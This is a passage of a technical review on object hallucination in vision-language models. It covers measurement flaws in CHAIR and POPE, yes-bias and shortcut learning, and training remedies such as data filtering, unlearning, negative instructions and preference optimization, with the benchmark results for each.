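Yue and colleagues also used the idea to filter data. They scored each training sample by how much it would lower the end token's probability where the model would otherwise tend to stop, minus how much it would teach the model to stop in the right place. Removing the worst 20% of samples lowered LLaVA's rate from 35.4% to 27.0%, while removing a random 20% left it at 35.5%. Removing the best 20% raised the rate to 46.6% and lengthened the model's captions from 58 words to 101, although the average length of the training answers hardly changed. These are single runs, and even the random filter lengthened the captions by 11 words, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the average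 length of the training answers is a poor guide to how long the model's answers will be.

Neither method improved results on POPE. LLaVA-1.5's F1 was 85.9 before the extra training and 86.0 after it. The retrained model stops sooner but doesn't recognise more objects, so it does no better on POPE's yes-or-no questions.

### Does detail always bring hallucination?

Most of this evidence uses CHAIR or similar measures. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* that such measures are unfair to detailed captions. They checked LLaVA-1.5's captions for 500 COCO photographs by hand and judged that more than 55% of the hallucinations CHAIR flagged were false positives. Some came from crude word matching, as when CHAIR counted "orange juice" as an orange, or counted cars as mentioned when a caption said there were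 none. Others were real objects, such as a laptop's keyboard, that the human captions and labels had left out.

Both faults get worse as captions get more detailed. Feng and colleagues also found that models name smaller objects later in a caption, and annotators tend to skip small objects. Some of the apparent rise in hallucination towards the end of long captions is therefore measurement error.

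This makes the end-token result look weaker, since shorter captions also have fewer chances to include errors that CHAIR would count. Yue and colleagues used a second measure, FaithScore, which checks each claim against the image with another model, but the score rose only from 87.0 to 88.4. The improvement is probably real, but smaller than it appears from the CHAIR figures.

Even so, length does matter. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) prompted InstructBLIP for short and long captions of COCO images and found about ten times as much hallucination in the long ones. Even if 55% of the hallucinations in the long captions were counted wrongly, and none of those in the short ones were, the long captions would still have about four and a half times as much. But hallucination doesn't always rise with length. When *HalluCXR*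 sorted descriptions of chest X-rays by length, 59.1% of the shortest fifth contained a hallucination, compared with 34.6% of the next fifth and 97.3% of the longest. One model that gave short, bad answers raised the figure for the shortest fifth.

Feng and colleagues think part of the problem is that each sentence a model writes becomes input for the next, so an early mistake or vague phrase can mislead it later. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 counted five people in a scene after writing "several", but four when the researchers hid its first sentence. In their alternative, the model writes short facts about the image in parallel, so none can influence the others, and then combines the best ones into a caption.

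For LLaVA-1.5, this raised their measure of detail from 25.47 to 25.79 and their measure of accuracy from 28.31 to 28.40. For MiniGPT-4, detail rose by more, but accuracy fell from 25.84 to 25.69. These differences are tiny, and both measures rely on CLIP, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge tends to overlook details. CLIP is especially unsuitable for evaluating LLaVA, whose own encoder is a CLIP model, because both may well miss the same objects.

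HallE-Control is stronger evidence for their case than their own experiment, because its captions became both longer and more accurate. The derivation also supports their case. The model can learn from details that the encoder transmits, and it has to guess only those that the encoder drops. The problem tends to be that detailed training data contain many details of both kinds.

### Higher resolution in newer models

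Most of these experiments use encoders that take images of 224 or 336 pixels per side. Many newer models accept much larger images, often by cutting them into tiles and encoding the tiles along with a smaller copy of the whole image. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that high-resolution input reduces hallucination and helps most with tasks that depend on fine detail.

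Tests on recent models mostly measure accuracy rather than hallucination. *LENS* (2025), a benchmark of perception and reasoning, compared the accuracy of several models at different resolutions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 46.5% at 640 by 640 pixels to 48.1% at 1,280 by 1,280, a small gain for four times as many pixels. Many models gained almost nothing from even higher resolutions, and InternVL3-2B's accuracy hardly changed with resolution. But a model could gain little accuracy on hard questions and still invent fewer objects in its captions.

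Higher resolution has evidently not solved the problem. *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025) includes Qwen2-VL, which adapts to the size of the image, and still uses three object detectors to refine the captions. Training descriptions have also become longer as encoders have improved, from COCO's short captions to Molmo2's very long ones. A better encoder reduces guessing only if the answers don't become more detailed at the same pace.

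## Training questions that can be answered without looking

A training answer can correctly describe something visible in an image without training the model to use the image. For example, the answer to "How many legs does the dog have?" is nearly always four, so a model can learn to give it from the question alone. This is shortcut learning, in which a model learns a cue that predicts the training answers without learning the skill its developers intended.

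The more predictable the answers are, the less a model can reduce its training error by using the images. Suppose 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions have the answer "yes". As in the example of the cups, a model that ignores the images does best by matching how often each answer occurs, so it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. Its average training error is then about 0.20, and using the images perfectly would reduce it only by that amount. The possible reduction would be 0.69 if half the answers were "yes" and zero if all of them were. A sharper image encoder wouldn't change this, because the visual information may already reach the language model.

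### Common objects and their usual companions

A few kinds of object, such as people and chairs, turn up again and again in COCO, the source of LLaVA's photographs. Li and colleagues, who introduced POPE, suspected that models tuned on such data would invent the objects that are most common there, or that most often accompany the objects in the picture. To check, they calculated a hit ratio over $n$ images:

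$$\text{HR}_A@k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{Hit}@k(i)}{\text{Hallucinated}(i)}$$

Here $\text{Hallucinated}(i)$ is the number of objects the model invented for image $i$, and $\text{Hit}@k(i)$ is how many of those are among the $k$ most common objects in COCO. For example, with $k = 10$, a model might invent four objects for one image, two of them among the ten most common, and one object for another image, also among the ten most common. The ratios are then 0.5 and 1, and their average is 0.75.

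The ten most common of COCO's 80 object types made up about half of the invented objects, ranging from 42% for MultiModal-GPT to 55% for mPLUG-Owl, with LLaVA at 46%. In photographs of dining tables, between 56% and 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with a dining table.

These figures show a correlation, and the tuning data need not be the cause. Objects common in COCO are also common in web captions and ordinary text, so a model could have learned to expect them before instruction tuning. MiniGPT-4 trained on none of LLaVA's samples, yet its hit ratio was almost exactly the same. A common object is also a sensible guess when a shape is hard to make out.

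POPE's yes-or-no questions give a more controlled comparison, because the absent objects change while the photographs stay the same. In all three versions of the test, InstructBLIP recognised about 94% of the objects that were present. Its accuracy and recall imply that it correctly denied 84% of absent objects chosen at random, 69% of common ones and only 55% of those that usually accompany something in the photograph. InstructBLIP evidently relies on which objects tend to appear together, though the test doesn't show where it learned this.

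Several newer studies look for the same effect by controlling what is in the image. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) selected photographs that contain a dining table but no person, cup or bottle, and found that a model often named the missing objects anyway. *HII-DPO* (2026) studies images from which an object has been removed, where the rest of the scene can still prompt a model to mention it. The paper suggests that this may happen partly because certain scenes and objects often appear together in the tuning data. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) also attributes the effect to associations learned in training, and tests for them by intervening instead of relying on correlation.

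### Hiding objects in training photographs

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 500 photographs from COCO's training set, which many models train on. They covered one object in each photograph with a black patch. Their test, POPEv2, pairs each question, such as "Is there a laptop in the image?", with both the original and the altered image. A model that uses the image should change its answer from yes to no.

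| Model | Said yes when the object was visible | Said no when it was covered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 95.4% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion | 92.8% | 66.2% |
| InternVL2, 26 billion | 87.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion | 94.6% | 64.2% |

LLaVA-1.5 still reported the covered object about half the time. Larger language models did not help, and in the Qwen2-VL family the largest model did worst. This may be because larger models are better at inferring what ought to be in a scene.

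A model may wrongly answer "yes" here even when it has used the image. If two people are looking at a black rectangle on a table, a laptop is a reasonable inference, and the patch itself looks rather like a screen. The table also doesn't establish that training on these particular photographs caused the errors, because it has no comparison with the same kind of patches on photographs the models had never trained on.

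To find where the errors arise, Li, Zhou and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect an object from the vectors inside a model. They trained the probes on unaltered images, so the probes couldn't learn to treat a black patch as a sign of absence. On the altered images, probes on the language model's final layer were still right about 95% of the time, while the model's own answers were right about 81%. The researchers conclude that the bias is mainly in the output head, the last set of weights, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible next word.

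The gap shows that the model had information it failed to use, but it is weaker evidence about the output head. A probe learns only to detect a given kind of object and can use any trace of it in the vectors. The output head has to choose among all possible words, and earlier layers may have left the information in a form it can't use. The result also differs from what Jing, Chen and colleagues found when they tested LLaVA's parts separately, which pointed to the encoder or the connector. Their tests used different questions, and errors can arise in more than one place.

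### Unlearning the association

Li, Zhou and colleagues then tried to remove the bias with a method called Obliviate:

1. The model describes images from its own training data again.
2. Software compares the objects in each new description with the correct ones and picks out those that are absent.
3. It cuts out the stretch of text that introduces each absent object, for example "there is a chair".
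4. Further training makes these stretches less probable, while ordinary training on correct answers continues alongside.

If $\delta$ stands for a stretch of text to unlearn, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha \sum_{\delta} \log p(\delta \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}, \text{preceding text})$$

The second term falls as $\delta$ becomes less probable, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it counts. Training changes only the output head, which holds about 2% of the model's weights.

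With Obliviate, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered "no" for 84.2% of the covered objects, up from 49.0%. Part of this gain came from answering "no" more often in general, as the published scores imply that the model recognised about 82% of visible objects, down from 95.4%. Overall accuracy still rose from 72% to about 83%, so the method did more than replace a bias towards "yes" with a bias towards "no".

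LLaVA-1.5's captions improved too. On a separate test, the share that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image fell from 46.7% to 34.7%, although shorter captions could account for some of this. The share fell much less for newer models, from 15.7% to 15.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and from 15.4% to 15.2% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

Restricting the change to the output head seems to matter. Applying the same kind of unlearning to all the weights of LLaVA-NeXT lowered its F1 on POPEv2 from 81.9 to 80.4, whereas Obliviate raised it to 83.4. This supports the researchers' view that the output head is a good place to correct the bias, even if the bias doesn't originate there.

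### Questions whose answer is always yes

Questions generated from a list of what is in a photograph are mostly about things that are there, so a model tuned on them can learn to answer "yes" whenever it is asked "Is there a …?" The early LLaVA answered "yes" to 95.4% of the questions in POPE's random version, 97.4% in the popular version and 99.1% in the adversarial version, although "yes" was correct for half the questions in each.

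LLaVA's captions named only about five objects on average, so its habit of answering "yes" seems to come from the yes-or-no format and doesn't show that it perceived all those objects. Models that balance "yes" and "no" more evenly give answers that are more consistent with their captions. Li and colleagues found that InstructBLIP said "no" to 1,303 objects in POPE and mentioned none of them in its captions.

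The yes-bias was much weaker in LLaVA-1.5, which answered "yes" to about half of the random questions. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023) reports that the share rose to 54% for the popular questions and 61% for the adversarial ones. A general preference for "yes" would raise all three figures equally, so the increase must come from which absent objects the questions ask about. LLaVA-1.5 still tended to answer "yes" about absent objects that usually appear with those in the image.

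### Adding questions whose answer is no

The obvious remedy is to train on questions about things that aren't in the image. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* with LRV-Instruction, a dataset of 400,000 samples covering 16 kinds of task. As with LLaVA's data, a text-only GPT-4 wrote the samples, but it was given more information about each photograph, typically captions and positions for 21 regions. The prompt limited answers to 30 words to leave less room for invented detail.

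The dataset mixes ordinary instructions with three kinds of negative instruction:

- Some mention an object, activity or attribute that is not in the image.
- Some mention an object that is in the image but describe it wrongly, such as a woman in clothes of the wrong colour.
- Some change a fact about a chart or news photograph. For a chart of COVID-19 cases in Japan, for example, the question is whether it shows influenza cases in France.

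The training answer to a negative instruction explains what is wrong with the instruction. Ten annotators checked 500 samples and judged 91% of the instructions appropriate and 85% of the answers acceptable. If that sample is typical, about 60,000 of the 400,000 answers are not acceptable, so the dataset still contains false statements even though it reduces one kind of weak grounding.

Liu, Lin and colleagues trained two models on the new data and tested them on MME's yes-or-no questions:

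| Model | Accuracy when the answer is yes | Accuracy when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, original | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| MiniGPT-4, LRV-Instruction | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| mPLUG-Owl, original | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| mPLUG-Owl, LRV-Instruction | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Both models improved more on questions whose answer is "no", and neither lost accuracy on the others, so they didn't simply switch to saying "no". For mPLUG-Owl, the researchers replaced only the LLaVA samples in its tuning data. But the new samples also differ from LLaVA's in length, number and variety, so the negative instructions may not account for all of the improvement.

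A second experiment varied only the ratio of positive to negative instructions in the training data. After training on positive instructions alone, the model was right on every positive test instruction but on fewer than a tenth of the negative ones. With two positive examples for each negative one, it was right on 95% of the positive instructions and between 50% and 60% of the negative ones. With equal numbers, it was right on 92% and more than 80%. After training on negative instructions alone, it was right on 10% of the positive instructions and over 90% of the negative ones. When trained on only one type, the model had learned to give the same answer almost regardless of the image, as expected from the calculation at the start of this section.

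A model trained on balanced answers can still take shortcuts. On POPE, the retrained mPLUG-Owl was right on 86% of the random questions but only 65% of the adversarial ones. One reason may be that GPT-4 chose absent objects that are too easy to reject. Hu and colleagues found that the absent objects in LRV-Instruction differ from those that models hallucinate, citing a question about a giraffe in an indoor scene. A model can learn to answer "no" to that question by recognising the room, without checking what is in it. Liu, Lin and colleagues describe their absent objects as plausible, giving the example of a zebra in place of an elephant, so the dataset evidently contains both plausible and implausible ones. Hu and colleagues instead write their negative questions about objects that a particular model tends to hallucinate.

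LLaVA-1.5 gave balanced answers on POPE, but it still had a yes-bias on questions about attributes and facts. On HallusionBench, a test that includes charts and altered images, it was right on 92% of the questions whose answer is "yes" and only 15% of those whose answer is "no". The figures for the retrained mPLUG-Owl were 88% and 47%.

LRV-Instruction may also make a model's descriptions less varied. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare descriptions by models tuned on different datasets, and reported this effect alongside a reduction in hallucination. They were promoting a rival method, but the finding is plausible because a model trained on answers of under 30 words gets little practice in describing a whole scene.

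### Measuring whether a sample needs the image

Many other training questions have answers that common sense supplies, and finding them by hand in a large mixture would take too long. Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VisNec*, score each sample automatically by having the model predict the training answer twice, once with the image and once without:

$$S = \mathcal{L}(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{image})$$

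$\mathcal{L}$ is the usual training error. For the run without the image, they replace the image vectors with padding and prevent the model from attending to it. The following example uses invented probabilities and answers of one token:

| Question and training answer | Probability without the image | Probability with the image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the grass? Green | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
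| What number is on the bus? 7 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 3.91 |
| Is it outdoors? Yes (the photograph shows a living room) | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 |

The image hardly helps with the grass, helps a great deal with the bus, and makes the false answer about the living room less likely. One of Dong and colleagues' real cases, which resembles the last row, scored −1.21 because the training answers called an indoor scene outdoor and gave the position of a woman who wasn't in the picture. A sample about whether a cow's horn is large or small scored 0.21, and one that asked for descriptions of regions given by coordinates scored 3.47.

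Lee and Hwang get nearly the same measure by comparing real and blurred images. Their sentence about a white cat scored 0.92 with the matching photograph, 0.41 with one of a cat of another colour and −0.52 with one of a dog.

In principle, a low score can flag all three kinds of weakly grounded data. A false answer tends to score below zero if the model can detect the error from the image. A guessable answer scores near zero, and so does a true detail that the model can't detect. The score doesn't distinguish these two cases, although the first needs a different question and the second needs a better encoder.

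Dong and colleagues first grouped the samples into 20 clusters by the meaning of the question, because some tasks get higher scores than others. They then dropped every sample that scored zero or less and kept the highest-scoring ones in each cluster, up to 15% of the data. The averages below cover ten benchmarks, relative to the same model trained on all the data.

| Model and data | Average, random 15% | Average, VisNec's 15% | POPE, all data | POPE, random 15% | POPE, VisNec's 15% |
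|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, its own mixture | 94.2% | 100.2% | 86.4 | 84.9 | 86.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Vision-Flan | 96.7% | 115.8% | 85.7 | 83.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5's mixture | 98.7% | 104.0% | 87.5 | 88.1 | 88.5 |

Selecting data with VisNec clearly works better than selecting it at random, and both parts of the score are necessary. On LLaVA-1.5's mixture, selecting by the error without the image alone gave 95.6%, and selecting by the error with the image alone gave 94.0%, slightly worse than random selection. Selection and training together took 23 GPU-hours, compared with 76 for training on all the data.

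The results provide much less evidence about hallucination. POPE is the only test in the comparison made up entirely of questions about whether objects are present, and LLaVA-1.5's score on it fell slightly with one dataset and by almost four points with the other. The comparison includes no count of false statements in captions.

The large gain with Vision-Flan is also puzzling. Scores rose from 55.6 to 74.5 on ScienceQA and from 46.0 to 57.1 on GQA, yet Lee and Hwang's measure suggests that these two tests depend on the image less than most. Training on a random 15% of the data gave a ScienceQA score of 62.1, which is also higher than training on all of it, so some of the gain came from using less data. Lee and Hwang's ranking also has a weakness. They measured the benchmarks with a captioning model, which tends to start a caption when it receives an image, and this could make a short answer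 less probable even if the image is useful.

Benchmarks can have the same flaw as the training data. *DatBench* (2026) tested 27 models on the text of existing test questions, without the images, and found that over 70% of the questions in the general category could be answered this way. Lucky guesses may explain some of these, but a model that has learned to rely on the text can score well on such tests. Han and colleagues saw this when training without images raised scores on knowledge questions.

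Newer models also rely on text when it is available. *Watch and Learn* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on tasks that it had to work out from example images. With two examples, its average score was 76.0 when the instruction described the task and 44.2 when it gave no hint. The model did almost perfectly when the researchers gave it the examples as text, so its difficulty was in learning from the images.

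### Changing what the model has to predict

Developers can also keep all their data and make the image more useful for predicting it. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, train the model to predict the instruction as well as the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{instruction} \mid \text{image}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction})$$

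The second term is the ordinary objective. The first rewards using the image even when the answer is guessable. The model can easily predict "four" from the question about the dog's legs, but it needs the photograph to predict that the question will be about a dog. Zhou and colleagues leave stock phrases, such as "Answer the question using a single word or phrase", out of the first term because the image doesn't help to predict them. In a test on a small model, predicting whole instructions raised the average score by 6%, and leaving out the stock phrases increased the gain to 11%.

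To check whether the model relied more on images, the researchers compared the probability it assigned to the correct answer when shown the real image and when shown random noise. The difference was 9% larger than after ordinary tuning. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 48.6% to 46.2%, and accuracy on the adversarial version of POPE rose from 85.2% to 85.6%. These gains are small, but training took less than 1% longer.

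Scores improved by 0.7% on general questions about images, 5.6% on charts and text, and 11.5% on captions. Some training instructions include words that appear in the image, so learning to predict them gives the model practice in reading, which can explain the gain in reading text. The captioning gain is harder to interpret because the score measures similarity to human captions. It may have risen because the model kept more of the short caption style it learned in the alignment stage, as Zhou and colleagues also suggest.

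*V-GIFT* adds new samples instead. Its developers generate three kinds of task from images, without human labels:

- The model states whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
- It matches marked points in a greyscale version of a photograph to a shuffled list of their original colours.
- It finds the point in a second picture that corresponds to a marked point in the first.

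Software chooses the rotation at random, so a model that uses only the text can't do better than 25% accuracy. These tasks are a small addition to the tuning data, 10% for LLaVA-1.5 and 3% for OneVision-1.5.

The average gains on four benchmarks that emphasise perception were 0.9 points for each of two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and 1.2 points for OneVision-1.5. The developers ran each experiment three times, which makes such small differences more credible. They also trained OneVision-1.5 on 3% more ordinary data as a control, and its average hardly changed (from 65.7 to 65.6), so the gain came from the kind of task, not from extra training.

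The effect of the new tasks depended heavily on when the model was trained on them. One version of LLaVA-1.5 averaged 57.8 without them and 58.7 when the developers mixed them into instruction tuning. A separate stage before instruction tuning left the average at 57.7, probably because later training overrode what the model had learned. Ordinary training on the new tasks after instruction tuning cut the average to 39.9, with a POPE score of 50.2, because the model lost much of its ability to follow other instructions.

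Even the mixed version raised POPE scores by only 0.1 to 0.5 points. Recognising that a photograph is upside down requires the model to use the image, but doesn't teach it to check for a cup before mentioning one. Zhou and colleagues' method comes closer to teaching that skill because it links the image to the objects that people ask about. But if a training question presupposes something that isn't in the photograph, the first term also trains the model to produce that false detail.

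## What later training repairs, and what current models still get wrong

Most of the remedies described so far train the model to imitate better answers. Developers clean the data, add questions whose answer is "no", or leave the end token out of the loss where an answer continues. This approach is limited because each example trains the model only on the words of one good answer.

Suppose a photograph shows a bare kitchen table, and the training answer is "A wooden table by a window." Training makes these words more probable and other words in the same positions less probable. But the example doesn't show what should follow "On the table there is a", so the model may still continue with "cup". Xu (2026) also points out, in *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift*, that training by imitation has no explicit penalty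 for a plausible false answer.

### Learning from pairs of answers

Preference training adds a penalty for answers that aren't grounded in the image. Each example has two answers to the same request, one grounded and one not, and training makes the grounded answer more probable relative to the other.

An early case is LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2023. People compared pairs of LLaVA's answers and chose the one that hallucinated less. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices with the help of captions and other facts about the image. Reinforcement learning then trained LLaVA to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

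Direct preference optimization (DPO), also from 2023, does without the reward model. For each pair, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image and the request, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training began. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the frozen copy, because a smaller change is enough to lower the loss.

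In an invented example, someone asks what colour the chair is in a photograph that has no chair. The frozen copy gives "There is no chair" a probability of 0.02 and "The chair is brown" 0.4. The two models start out identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.2 and lowers that of the false one to 0.04, the bracket becomes 4.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.49.

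The DPO loss depends only on how the good answer's probability changes relative to the false one's. The loss can fall even when the good answer becomes less likely, as long as the false one's probability falls by a larger factor, so DPO doesn't guarantee that the good answer becomes more likely. DPO also doesn't require the model to use the image. If the preferred answer is usually a denial, the model can lower the loss by denying things in general.

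Later methods mostly differ in where the pairs come from. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. SENTINEL builds its pairs automatically from single sentences, OPA-DPO bases them on the model's own current answers, and Antidote includes questions that wrongly assume an object is present.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning on the same questions

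Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, tested how much a penalty adds to imitation. They used a language model to alter questions about photographs so that each question conflicted with its image, and people checked the results. One question asks what colour the ball is, but the picture shows a surfing dog and no ball.

For imitation, each model trained on 10,000 reference answers that point out the conflict. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers to 1,000 questions, and a language model scored each answer +1 if it agreed with the reference and −1 if it didn't, so the model was penalized for its own false statements. The table gives the share of test answers that accepted the false premise.

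| Model (7 billion parameters) | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 83.6% | 52.3% | 29.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.0% | 42.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 48.0% | 32.0% | 20.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 70.6% | 70.3% | 57.2% |

Imitation helped three of the four models a good deal, so a model can learn to question premises without a penalty for each false answer. Reinforcement learning helped more but was unstable. With it, InstructBLIP began to produce long, repetitive replies, its average quality score fell from 1.85 to 1.48 out of 4, and it lost about three quarters of its performance on two general benchmarks. The other models kept most of their general ability.

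Every test question has a premise that its image contradicts, so a model that rejected every premise would score very well. A fair test also needs questions whose premise is true.

### HalluScope: objects the question takes for granted

Khayatan and colleagues built such a test, HalluScope, from COCO photographs, with four questions for each photograph. For a baseball scene, the first three ask whether it contains a baseball bat (present), a statue (absent and unrelated) and a baseball cap (absent but plausible). The fourth is worded as if the cap were there: "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"

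To find plausible absent objects, they measured how much more often two objects appear together than they would by chance. If caps appear in 5% of images and bats in 2%, both would appear by chance in 0.1%. If both actually appear in 1%, the ratio is 10. For each absent object, they added up the logarithms of its ratios with the objects in the scene, ignoring negative values, and then chose the object with the highest total.

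| Model (7 billion parameters) | Right on present objects | Right on unrelated absent objects | Right on plausible absent objects | Did not accept the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 94.9% | 89.2% | 58.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.3% | 96.6% | 85.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 94.1% | 95.2% | 80.7% | 64.4% |

Qwen2-VL correctly denied 85.3% of the plausible absent objects when asked about them directly, but when a question assumed they were present, it avoided that false premise only 58.0% of the time. So for at least 27% of the questions, it described an object it could correctly identify as absent. For LLaVA-1.5, the figure is at least 52%. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that hallucinations in modern models come mainly from what the instruction presupposes and from learned associations, and much less from weak vision.

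The results support this for questions of this kind. They don't show what causes most errors in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the fourth question to provoke a mistake. The objects present in the images may also be easier to see than the small details that appear late in long captions. The scoring could inflate the models' scores, because an answer that never mentions the object counts as a success, and because the researchers used Qwen2-VL to help verify doubtful labels in a test they then used to evaluate it.

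### HalluVL-DPO: what the repair costs

The same researchers used DPO to correct these errors. They generated 27,400 images with Stable Diffusion so they could specify which objects to include and leave out, then checked the images with an object detector. Each preference pair consisted of a model's two answers to the same question, one given with a correct hint and the other with a misleading one.

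In the first version by Khayatan and colleagues, only one of the two prompts contained a hint, and Qwen2-VL's preferred descriptions averaged 95 tokens while its rejected ones averaged 185. A model trained only on those descriptions learned to write captions that were more than 70% shorter. The researchers therefore added two kinds of pairs in which both descriptions are nearly the same length. In one, both prompts contain hints. In the other, they replace a sentence in a description with a false one, such as "There is a dog visible in the image", and let the model continue from there.

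They also multiplied each pair's loss by a weight $w$ from 1 to 3, which is highest when one answer mentions an object that the other doesn't. The final training used about 20,000 pairs and updated only the language model. The table shows results before and after training with this weighting. They trained Qwen2.5-VL on pairs generated with Qwen2-VL.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL |
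|---|---|---|---|
| HalluScope: did not accept the false premise | 5.9 → 84.7% | 58.0 → 82.8% | 64.4 → 75.3% |
| HalluScope: right on present objects | 94.9 → 84.3% | 93.3 → 92.0% | 94.1 → 93.9% |
| CP-Bench: rejected a false premise | 0.5 → 73.5% | 19.2 → 75.0% | 28.8 → 52.4% |
| CP-Bench: accepted a true premise | 100 → 72.4% | 88.0 → 69.6% | 81.8 → 75.9% |
| Captions with an absent object | 53.0 → 14.8% | 37.8 → 19.4% | 28.6 → 24.9% |
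| MM-Vet (open-ended questions) | 38.0 → 35.6 | 64.6 → 66.9 | 72.4 → 72.7 |

The drawback is clearest on CP-Bench, a test from the developers of Antidote, where the retrained LLaVA-1.5 failed to acknowledge the object in more than a quarter of the questions where it was present. Khayatan and colleagues consider this a good trade-off where safety matters, but telling someone that a visible bus isn't there is also a false answer.

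The training also made the models better at telling true premises from false ones. Averaged over both kinds of premise, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on CP-Bench rose from 50% to 73% and Qwen2-VL's from 54% to 72%. A shift from accepting to denying alone would have left the average unchanged.

The improvement in captions is harder to judge because these results include no measure of coverage. Results from other methods also show that better captions don't stop a model from accepting false premises. SENTINEL lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an absent object to 9.0%, below HalluVL-DPO's result, but the model still accepted 95% of HalluScope's false premises. When Khayatan and colleagues removed one type of pair from their data, performance fell mainly on tests with similar questions. But removing pairs that differ only in an attribute, such as the colour of some lights, lowered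 scores on all the benchmarks.

### Stage-wise training at Meta

Xu's work at Meta applies DPO to a larger model that uses the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as its language model. The model is first trained by imitation on a broad set of image questions, then with DPO on roughly 50,000 to 120,000 preference pairs. Many of these pairs involve spatial relations, hard-to-read text or false premises, such as a question about the car in a garage that has no car.

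The rejected answers are as detailed as the preferred ones and differ from them only slightly. This is meant to stop the model from learning that shorter answers are better. Xu also gave long answers extra weight and expanded some of the preferred answers, to teach the model to give details where the image supports them.

Three language models compared answers from the trained model and a baseline on about 839 requests:

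| Judge | Baseline better | Trained model better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.7% | 32.9% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 37.7% | 26.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.6% | 37.8% | 26.2% |

The trained model won between 54% and 57% of the comparisons, excluding ties and failures. This modest preference is unlikely to be chance, but it is weak evidence about hallucination. Judges of this kind tend to favour informative answers even when they are less accurate, and Xu gives no CHAIR or POPE score. The standard benchmark scores come from the model after the first stage, so they can't show whether preference training harmed other abilities.

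The examples suggest that the trained model guesses less. When asked how many pages a book has, or what food costs when no price is visible, the earlier model guessed and the trained one replied that the image didn't show it. Xu acknowledges that this caution sometimes makes descriptions less rich. In another example, GPT and Gemini models named the species of an unclear insect, while the trained model declined to. These examples were selected, so they can't establish which model hallucinates least.

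### See or Guess: harder questions about the same images

Preference training and reinforcement learning are now common, but many recent models still fail on hard visual questions. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images from existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. Gemini based three of them on the original question or on simpler sub-questions, and wrote the hardest from the image alone. The table shows seven of the eleven models they tested.

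| Model | Original question | Hardest new question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.8% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 42.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 10.0% |

Singla and colleagues describe a wide gap between proprietary and open models on the hardest questions, but the small open model Qwen3.5-9B did best of all. They also did not test the proprietary developers' strongest current models.

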